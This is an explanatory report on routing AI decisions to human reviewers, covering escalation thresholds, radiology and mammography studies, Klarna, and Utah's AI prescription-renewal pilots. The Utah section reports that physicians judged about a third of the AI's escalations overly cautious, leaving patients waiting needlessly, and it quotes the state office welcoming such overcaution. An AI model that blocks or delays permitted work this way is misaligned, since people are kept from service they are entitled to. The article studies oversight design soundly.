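Some companies already rely heavily on AI checkers. At A Place for Mom, which helps families find care for older relatives, a software team puts code through a ten-stage review by several AI agents, according to AAIF, an industry body. In ten months, the team produced 3,478 pull requests and merged 2,822 of them, or 81%. These figures show that a team can work at that pace with AI doing much of the review, but they don't show how many merged changes contained errors.

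An automated check can be worth running even if it is much worse than a lawyer. In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, software that costs $1 per contract, fixes 30% of the errors and introduces no new ones would pay for itself once the average error costs about $170.

Whether the lawyer's review is still worth paying for depends on which errors the software finds. Of the 20 errors in 1,000 contracts, she would fix 10 on her own and the software would fix 6. If she would have missed those 6, together they fix 16, and her review pays whenever an error costs more than about $5,600. If she would have fixed all 6 anyway, the two together fix no more errors than she would alone, and her review pays only when an error costs more than about $22,000.

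## Deciding which cases go to a person

A firm that is short of reviewers can escalate (pass to a person) the cases where human review helps most and let AI finish the rest. The hard part is identifying those cases before anyone has read them.

### From a score to a decision

The most obvious sign that a case needs a person is that the AI has low confidence in its answer. Many systems can estimate the probability that an answer is right, but the firm has to check those estimates against results on past cases. If the AI gave a 95% probability for each of its answers on 100 past contracts and only 80 were right, the firm should treat its "95%" as 80%.

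A model can also assign high confidence to its answer on a kind of case that is new to it, so the firm needs to score cases for novelty. For example, software can measure how closely a new contract resembles contracts the firm has already tested the AI on. But the AI can still get a case wrong when the match is close. In Humanity's First Exam, the best models often failed one question while getting three close variants right.

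Firms need to score a case's stakes separately from its uncertainty. A contract with a 1% chance of a $500,000 mistake has an expected loss of $5,000, while one with a 20% chance of a $1,000 mistake has an expected loss of $200. A firm that looked only at uncertainty would send the second contract to a lawyer and release the first without review.

The firm then sets a threshold for escalating cases. By the cost rule in the previous section, a case should go to a person if the review would pay for itself. Some firms already escalate cases. LawFairy flags immigration questions that require judgement, and Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, passes some requests to doctors.

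Finally, someone has to check the cases that the AI released, because reviewing only the escalated ones won't reveal how many errors got through. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, recommends setting aside time for checks and recording both error rates and false acceptances. It also recommends making it easy to take work back from AI, because firms under pressure tend to delegate more and more.

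### What sorting can gain

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. It is confident about 800 of them, where it makes 12 errors, and uncertain about 200, where it makes 38. If people handle the 200 uncertain cases instead and get 92% right, they make 16 errors. The total falls from 50 to 28, and people handle only a fifth of the cases. (If the uncertain cases take twice as long as the others, that is a third of the work.)

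The gain comes from choosing which cases go to a person. If the firm sent people 200 cases picked at random, they would make 16 errors at 92% accuracy. The AI would make about 10 on the same cases, so the total number of errors would rise to 56.

The gain depends on two assumptions, and the table shows the effect of changing each one separately and then both together. People, like the AI, may find the uncertain cases hard and get only 84% right. The AI may also be confidently wrong more often, so that 32 of its 50 errors are among the 800 cases it releases.

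| Situation | Errors in the 800 released cases | Errors in the 200 cases people handle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| People find the cases hard | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| The AI is often confidently wrong | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Both | 32 | 32 | 64 |

With both problems, the firm pays people to handle 200 cases and ends up with more errors than if it had left everything to the AI. It could avoid this by measuring its people's accuracy on the cases it escalates, rather than on all cases. In the original example, the AI gets 81% of the uncertain cases right, so escalating them reduces errors only if people get more than 81% right.

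Errors made with high confidence are harder to detect. If a lawyer checks a random 100 of the 800 released cases, her sample has about a one in five chance of containing none of the 12 errors. A clean sample of that size is weak evidence that the threshold is safe, so the firm has to keep sampling.

Escalating uncertain cases may also keep reviewers alert, because the AI is wrong in about one in five of those cases, compared with one in 20 overall. The firm still has to decide whether to show reviewers the AI's answer.

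### Why advice didn't help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each X-ray, the radiologists estimated the probability of various problems and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they had only the image, and sometimes they also had an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history or both. The AI used only the image. The researchers scored all answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

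The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's estimates made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, and less accurate when it was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. To measure them, they modelled how a radiologist combines the AI's evidence with her own opinion:

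log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(her own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how far the AI's estimate should shift the odds of disease. If a radiologist combined everything correctly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

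For example, suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts this patient's chance at 30%. The AI also estimates 30%, based on the same shadow. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence and gives it full weight, she goes up to 62%. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she ends up at about 40%. Underweighting the AI reduces her error here, but it makes too little use of useful information when the AI has detected something she missed.

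### Next to the AI rather than with it

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's estimate and a cost of $10 per patient for a radiologist's time. When the AI was confident that a patient was healthy, its advice improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, the radiologists did better than the AI, and its advice made them worse. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the advice. As a result, a radiologist with AI was the best choice in few cases.

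The best split of cases between the AI and radiologists depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should decide about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The most accurate split would lead to fewer costly mistakes than radiologists working alone and save $4.90 of their time per patient.

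This is good evidence that giving experts more information can make their judgements worse, and that a firm should test escalation with and without showing them the AI's answer. But nobody ran the split in a clinic, and radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the hard ones. The AI was a research team's image classifier, published in 2019, and a current system that also read the clinical history would remove some of the radiologists' advantage. Agarwal and colleagues say the result may not carry over to generative AI.

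The radiologists' mistakes may also be fixable. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best split would give many more patients to a radiologist with AI. Another option is to change the AI. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI may be a better partner if it draws on information the person doesn't have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) also makes the overlap between the person's information and the AI's central to its theory of when combining the two helps. For a lawyer who has already read the contract, an AI that searches the firm's old disputes may therefore be more useful than one that reads the same contract again.

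Which person gets the case also matters. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 real scans for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it.

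When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, radiologists and the AI later agreed that 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may have cleared other clots by then, and patients who had another scan may not be typical.

### Testing a threshold

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested their rule on new people. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and earned bonuses for accuracy. GPT-4o had already estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers had adjusted its estimates to match how often such statements were true.

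Based on results from 1,501 participants, the best rule was to let the AI decide when it put the probability of truth below 33% or above 69%, and to have a person decide the rest.

| Who decides | Accuracy, measured or predicted from the first group |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People with AI, for every statement | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.8% |
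| AI when confident, otherwise people with AI | 75.1% |

The researchers then tested all of these designs except AI alone on a second group, and every result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. As in radiology, showing people the AI's estimate on the escalated cases made little difference, although here it did no harm.

Escalation was less than two percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, largely because people also struggled with the uncertain statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people who saw it were right only 62% of the time. Professionals might do better, but the AI has improved too. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best rule would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before. It would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. A firm should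 recalculate its threshold whenever it changes models, and may find that it no longer needs one.

### Sweden's breast-screening trial

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the largest real-world test of this kind of sorting, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Ordinary breast screening uses two radiologists per mammogram, and Lund University notes that such specialists are in short supply. In the trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

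*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table also includes the detection and workload figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

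| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The saving is close to the most this design could achieve, since reading every mammogram once instead of twice would save 50%.

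The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the trial was designed to test whether AI would raise the rate by more than 20%, and an increase that large falls outside the range. This is strong evidence that a second radiologist adds little on low-scoring mammograms when the first has AI support.

The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but only about two fewer appeared between screenings. So most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or never have caused symptoms. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Finding those earlier may well save lives, but the trial didn't measure deaths.

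MASAI also can't show what would happen if no radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms. Data from Norway suggest this would be risky. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it gave the top score to only 44.5% of the interval cancers, almost the same as the older version's 45.0%.

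Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer would have had only one reader. Some of those cancers were probably too small for an AI or a second radiologist to see at the time. But the newer AI got better at finding the cancers that people already caught, not the ones they missed. A firm that tests its AI only against its own reviewers' past decisions could see the same kind of improvement and think that its released cases had become safer.

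Other screening programmes use AI to add checks instead of removing them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This can catch cancers that both radiologists missed, but it doesn't save them any reading time.

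### When customers ask for a person

A customer may want a person even when the AI is right. Suppose a shopper asks where her refund is, gets the correct date and still asks to speak to someone because she is worried about paying her rent. Transferring her may be well worth doing, even though there is no error to correct. Another shopper gets a friendly but wrong answer about a late fee, thanks the AI and pays. A button for reaching a person won't help him because he doesn't know he has a reason to use it.

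Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known case of a firm that moved customer service to AI and then restored access to people. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, writes that the company laid off hundreds of workers after introducing AI but found that it needed experts for complicated cases. Klarna kept the AI, and in November 2025 chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that it did the work of more than 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

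Klarna has since given AI more to do. In November 2026, it offered a small group of users an assistant that can help with shopping, bookings and returns (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*). Klarna (2026) also reported more than 120 million customers and a 27% rise in revenue in the second quarter. So poor AI service hasn't obviously driven customers away, although people may choose Klarna for its payment plans whatever they think of its support.

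None of these figures measures how often the AI gives a wrong answer or how often a person corrects one. The equivalent of 853 agents measures how much work the AI does, and could include conversations it handled badly. Klarna's change of course is therefore reasonable evidence that some customers need or want people, but not that people were catching many of the AI's errors.

Transferring only the customers who ask for a person can miss most of the AI's errors. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, the AI gives 50 wrong answers and 100 customers ask for a person. If 15 of those 100 had received a wrong answer, staff can correct at most 15 errors. The other 85 transfers satisfy a preference, while 35 customers leave with a wrong answer.

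A firm could separate the two by recording whether staff changed the AI's answer after each transfer, and by checking a random sample of conversations in which the customer didn't ask for a person. To measure the preference itself, it could offer a person to a random half of the customers who received correct answers, and see whether that half was more satisfied or more likely to come back than the other.

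### Tasks that favour a person

Scores sort cases within one kind of work, but some kinds of work need more human involvement from the start. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists features of a task to consider before delegating it, including how much context it needs, how subjective success is, how easy the result is to verify and whether it can be undone.

**Missing context.** The radiologists did better with the clinical history, which the AI didn't have. If the missing facts are in a file, the firm should try giving it to the AI, where privacy rules allow. If nobody has written them down, as with the chief executive's promise on the phone, the AI's uncertainty score may be low because it doesn't account for them, so the firm can't rely on that score to escalate the case.

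An AI's uncertainty score can't show whether a person should decide a case that depends on contested values. For example, an AI can estimate a client's chances in court, but however confident it is in that estimate, the client should decide, with her lawyer's help, whether to accept a modest settlement or risk a trial.

**Irreversible harm.** A firm can correct a bad redline before anyone signs the contract, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster. The harder the harm is to reverse, the more readily the firm should send the case to a person, if that person is likely to spot the problem. Sometimes it is cheaper to make the action reversible, for example by holding large payments to new suppliers for a day.

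If the only way to check the AI's work is to do it again, the firm may do better to give the job to a person from the start. But few jobs are entirely like that. *DelegateEval* (2026) describes a rule from *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which is to keep splitting a job until each part has a result that someone can reliably verify. In a contract, software can check the dates, the payment terms and the cap on liability. It can't check in the same way whether the firm should give up that cap to win an important customer, so a person should decide that.

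## Reducing review in stages in Utah's prescription pilot

A firm that isn't yet sure of its AI can begin by reviewing every case, then check fewer as evidence of safety builds up. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals, using an AI from the company Doctronic.

Normally only licensed professionals can authorise a prescription renewal. But Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can relax a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), officials said they wanted to test whether AI could reduce the delays that leave patients without their medicine.

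### What the AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the pilot's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. For 12 months, Doctronic's AI may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment.

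The agreement lists about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

Patients upload an identity document and a selfie and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). Under the agreement, they also photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The AI matches the name, then checks Surescripts, a database of drugs pharmacies have dispensed, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.

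Otherwise, the AI asks how the patient takes the drug, what it is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, current symptoms, recent changes in health and any blood tests the patient should have had. Suppose a man wants another 90 days of a blood pressure pill but says he now feels faint when he stands up. The pill may be lowering his pressure too far, so the AI should escalate his request.

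Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong.

### The three phases

In phase one, a physician must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians afterwards review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

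Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company checks only 10% of cases in phase two. But the signed agreement, which is the better authority, requires a review of the decisions for all 1,000 patients. The office's list of later contract changes doesn't include a cut to 10%, so the article may have confused phase two with phase three.

Physicians review every case in phase one and only a sample in phase three. In phase two, they review every case, but patients no longer wait for the review. This saves no reviewer time, and a patient may take the wrong pill for several days before anyone notices. That risk is reasonable for a drug that does little harm in a week, but not for one that can cause a dangerous bleed.

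### The first results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026, all from phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report them as percentages. The table converts those percentages to counts per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal (72%)** | **720** |
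| First physician agreed (91% of those) | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| **AI escalated the request (28%)** | **280** |
| Physician agreed with the escalation (69% of those) | 193 |
| Physician judged it overly cautious (31% of those) | 87 |

At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could raise this figure but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 cases the first had approved and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

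The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report written about three months into the pilot, describes the reported disagreements as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had heard of no serious safety incidents by then. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

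The 87 overly cautious escalations were also errors of a kind, because those patients waited for a physician they apparently didn't need. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, but the office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

A physician who agrees with the AI may be making the same mistake, because physicians in the pilot judged whether renewal was appropriate based on what the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that a hospital had stopped one of her drugs the week before, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as a success.

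The office's memo lists what Surescripts can't reliably show, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy and hospital discharge notes. A new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, for example, matters for someone taking a common type of antidepressant. Adding reviewers won't help catch such a problem if they all see the same incomplete record.

A physician's disagreement with the AI doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging if the aim is to match a typical reviewer, but it doesn't show how often the AI and the physician are both wrong.

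The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The company gains if the AI passes, and a physician who keeps objecting delays her employer's product. There is no evidence that anyone approved a bad renewal for this reason. But even scrupulous physicians may share the company's ideas about how much information a renewal requires, and an outside doctor might want a blood test that none of them thinks necessary.

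The pre-launch evidence has a similar weakness. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders are among the study's authors. The study compared the AI with clinicians on new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

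In March there were no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state has since started one. It would be most useful if outside physicians saw the patient's full record and made their own decision before seeing the AI's. The evaluators should also follow patients long enough to find out whether anyone was harmed.

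### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because otherwise someone could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was safe because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one, and that medical professionals had vetted it before launch. They invited the board to examine the data.

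This is a fair answer to the demand for immediate suspension, provided the physicians review each renewal carefully. It doesn't address the board's main worry about what happens once they stop approving each one. The American College of Physicians (2026) raised the same worry in June, arguing that agreement rates alone can't establish safety. Before the AI renews anything by itself, the College wants independent evidence, including on whether it misses clinically significant problems.

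The board also somewhat idealises ordinary renewals. The office notes in its memo that a covering clinician often approves refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without a prescriber's authorisation. So the AI should have to match what patients would otherwise get, which is a hurried approval for some and no medicine for others.

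But the memo concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and can see her in person, while the AI has only text. It also accepts that missing records matter most for long-term conditions, the kind Doctronic treats. Stanford Law School adds that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in and check their general health.

The office considered requiring access to each patient's medical records but decided this would exclude too many people, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It recommended instead that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that it note why any patient declines both.

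The critics improved the pilot. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, and the office responded in a memo with new restrictions. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding before each refill and a physician to see the patient at about 90 days. It also wanted recent laboratory results on file for those drugs and for a blood pressure pill, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the list excludes drugs that need routine tests. People found that problem by reading the list, and agreement rates might never have exposed it.

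### Later changes and new pilots

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the latest changes to Doctronic's contract. The office has removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to reach phase two, but now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately and the office must approve the move.

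ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. The FAQ does not mention this switch. The pilot's first term was due to end in October 2026, and continuing it requires a new decision by the office.

Utah has expanded the programme. In October, the office signed agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's. The state had earlier asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

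Legion's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Nolla's AI goes further by diagnosing acne from a face scan and a questionnaire and writing the first prescription (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). It may prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and it must turn away or escalate severe cases and pregnant patients.

| Pilot | Approval before release | Review of every case after release | Later sample | Agreement needed to advance |
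|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients at first, now 250 prescriptions per medicine group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | 100 patients, two physicians each | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect | 95%, and no serious harm |

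Doctronic's first-physician agreement rate of 91% would fail both of the other companies' tests, and even its more generous figure of 97% would fail Legion's. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, since each pilot may count a request for more information differently. But a company should know before it starts what result would stop it from advancing, and Doctronic's pilot agreement lists the measures without setting passing scores.

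### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The AI may be extremely safe, or it may have been lucky. If its true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

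| Cases reviewed, with no serious error | Serious-error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 (a 10% sample of 1,000) | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This is why it matters whether phase two reviews every patient. If physicians check all 1,000 patients and find no serious errors, a serious-error rate above 0.3% is unlikely. If they check only 100, about 30 of the 1,000 patients could have received a seriously wrong decision without any of them appearing in the sample.

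The number of cases reviewed matters much more than the percentage. Reviewing 1% of 100,000 renewals provides as much evidence as reviewing all 1,000 in a smaller pilot. A contract that requires checking "5–10%" of cases therefore guarantees very little evidence if the service is small.

This limit holds only if reviewers recognise every serious error they see. If they catch only a fraction *c* of those errors, the limit rises to about 3/(*nc*). For example, if they catch half, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 2.4% after 250 apparently clean cases. The calculation also excludes errors that nobody could detect from the record, such as the drug the hospital stopped.

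An error-free sample can also include too few prescriptions for a dangerous group of drugs to show that they are handled safely. If only 10 of Doctronic's first 250 prescriptions had been for blood thinners, and all 10 had been error-free, the error rate for those drugs could still have been as high as 26%. The office's requirement of 250 prescriptions in each medicine group is therefore an improvement, although a group that mixes mild and dangerous drugs could still have the same problem.

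Meeting an agreement target also leaves the true disagreement rate uncertain. Legion could pass its 98% test with four disagreements in 250 requests, but the true rate could then be as high as 3.6%.

### When to reduce review

To decide when to reduce review, a firm can set the highest rate of serious errors it will accept for each type of case, then use the formula to work out how many clean cases it needs. If it will accept one serious error in 1,000 cases and its reviewers catch 75% of such errors, it needs about 4,000 clean cases. Utah's first two phases would provide only 1,250 if each patient made one request.

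The firm doesn't have to make clients wait while it collects all 4,000 cases. It might require approval before release for the first 400, which is enough to make an error rate above 1% unlikely. If any remaining errors are easy to reverse, it could then release the other 3,600 immediately and review each within a day or two, moving to sampling only after that. For a drug that can do lasting harm within a day, a physician should keep approving every case before release until the firm has met the stricter target.

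The acceptable rate should depend on how much harm an error could do and how well the existing service performs. A rash from an acne cream is much less serious than a stroke, so Utah could reasonably set a lower pass mark for Nolla than for a company that renews blood thinners. To find out how good ordinary renewals are, Utah could mix some from local clinics with Doctronic's and have outside physicians judge them all without knowing where each came from.

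One serious error needn't end a trial. A firm that finds one in its first 4,000 cases could fix the cause and restart the count. Someone outside the firm should classify errors, under rules the firm wrote beforehand, so that the firm can't relabel a serious error as minor because it was about to advance to the next stage.

Once the firm starts sampling, it should choose cases at random and set a minimum number for each group. It should also review every case that involves a side effect, as Nolla must, and every complaint. But it should leave those cases out of the error-rate estimate because they are more likely than average to involve a mistake.

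### When to restore it

For Nolla and similar pilots, a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach stops the AI from acting alone and brings back review of every case. Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic step, although the office can end it at any time. An automatic return to full review is sensible even after a single event, because one serious error in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.7%. The firm also can't know whether the error was a fluke until it has found the cause.

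Updating the AI also makes evidence from the previous version less reliable. Suppose an update raises the serious-error rate from 0.1% to 1% in a service with 1,000 renewals a month. About 10 patients would receive a seriously wrong decision in the first month, but a 10% sample would have a 37% chance of containing none of those errors. A review of all 1,000 renewals would almost certainly contain at least one.

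Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, warns in TechTarget that companies may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Regular updates are expected under Doctronic's agreement, but it has no rule for restarting the count after an update.

A firm can reduce the work of restarting by first running the new version on stored cases. If it makes the same decision as before in 990 of 1,000 cases, reviewers can begin with the 10 that changed. But the new version may also ask patients different questions, and the stored cases won't contain answers to those. After a new model or a change to how the AI questions patients, the firm should go back to approving live cases before release until it meets its first target again. After a small fix, such as a corrected drug name, a clean run on stored cases and a larger review sample may be enough.

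If Doctronic tunes its AI to be less cautious, the extra approvals will come from cases that it used to escalate. Its record on the 720 in 1,000 requests that it didn't escalate is weak evidence of how well it will handle them. Each newly eligible renewal should therefore need a physician's approval at first, even if the company has already moved to reviewing only a sample of the rest.

The same applies when the AI stays the same but takes on new kinds of cases. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. Thousands of good decisions about pills wouldn't show that it can handle injectables, so those should start in phase one.

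Other changes are gradual, so the firm has to watch for them. If the share of requests that the AI escalates rises from 28% to 40%, or the typical patient goes from taking two drugs to six, the firm should return to full review for the affected group until it knows why. A law firm that moves to sampling, as Garfield plans to, would also need to return to full review if debtors began answering its letters with long legal arguments written by AI.

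## Who answers for errors

However carefully a firm chooses which cases to review, some errors will reach clients, and someone will have to answer for them. A professional's signature may not settle who that is, because a professional can promise several different things by signing, and a client may now get some of them without the others.

### What a signature provides

Suppose the seller's lawyer signs off the redline that left unlimited liability in the sales contract. The seller may take her signature as evidence that she really checked the document. It also identifies someone who can explain the decision, someone a regulator can discipline, and someone who will pay for the loss. When she did the review herself, the seller normally got all of these. If she approved an AI's draft after four minutes, the regulator can still discipline her and her firm can still pay, but nobody has really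 checked the contract, and she may not know why the AI left the clause alone.

| Arrangement | Real check | Explanation | Someone to discipline | Someone to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted service | The lawyer's own work | Her reasons | The lawyer | The firm and its insurer |
| Full review | As good as her catch rate | Why she approved the draft, but perhaps not why the AI wrote it | The lawyer | The firm and its insurer |
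| Sampled review | For the sample only | Her reasons for the sample; test results and logs for the rest | The lawyer for the sample; whoever chose the sampling rule for the rest | The firm and its insurer |
| Autonomous delivery | Testing before release, monitoring afterwards | Logs, if the firm keeps them | The managers who set the limits | The firm and its insurer |

A client's claim is usually against the firm she hired, whether a person or software did the work. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and it made no difference that no employee had approved the answer. A firm therefore doesn't need an employee to sign off on every contract just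 so that clients can hold it liable.

### What lawyers' rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct, which US states adapt and enforce. Rule 5.3 covers help from anyone who isn't a lawyer. A firm's managers, and any lawyer who directly supervises such help, must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that keep it consistent with lawyers' duties. *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026) reports that the ABA changed the rule's title in 2012 from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", and that its comments covered services that rely on technology.

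The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies the existing rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. If she uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts, for example, she may not have to read them all, provided she has tested the tool on some of them by hand and found it accurate. That comes close to permitting sampled review, at least for summaries. But she can't leave work that calls for professional judgement entirely to AI.

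Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer must make reasonable efforts to supervise her assistants, and she can't hand that duty to software. An article in the National Law Review calls the duty "absolute", whether the assistant is a first-year associate or an AI agent, which is right about delegation but overstates how much the duty requires. A lawyer who tested the AI, set sensible limits and monitored the results might escape discipline for one bad redline, even if her firm had to compensate the client.

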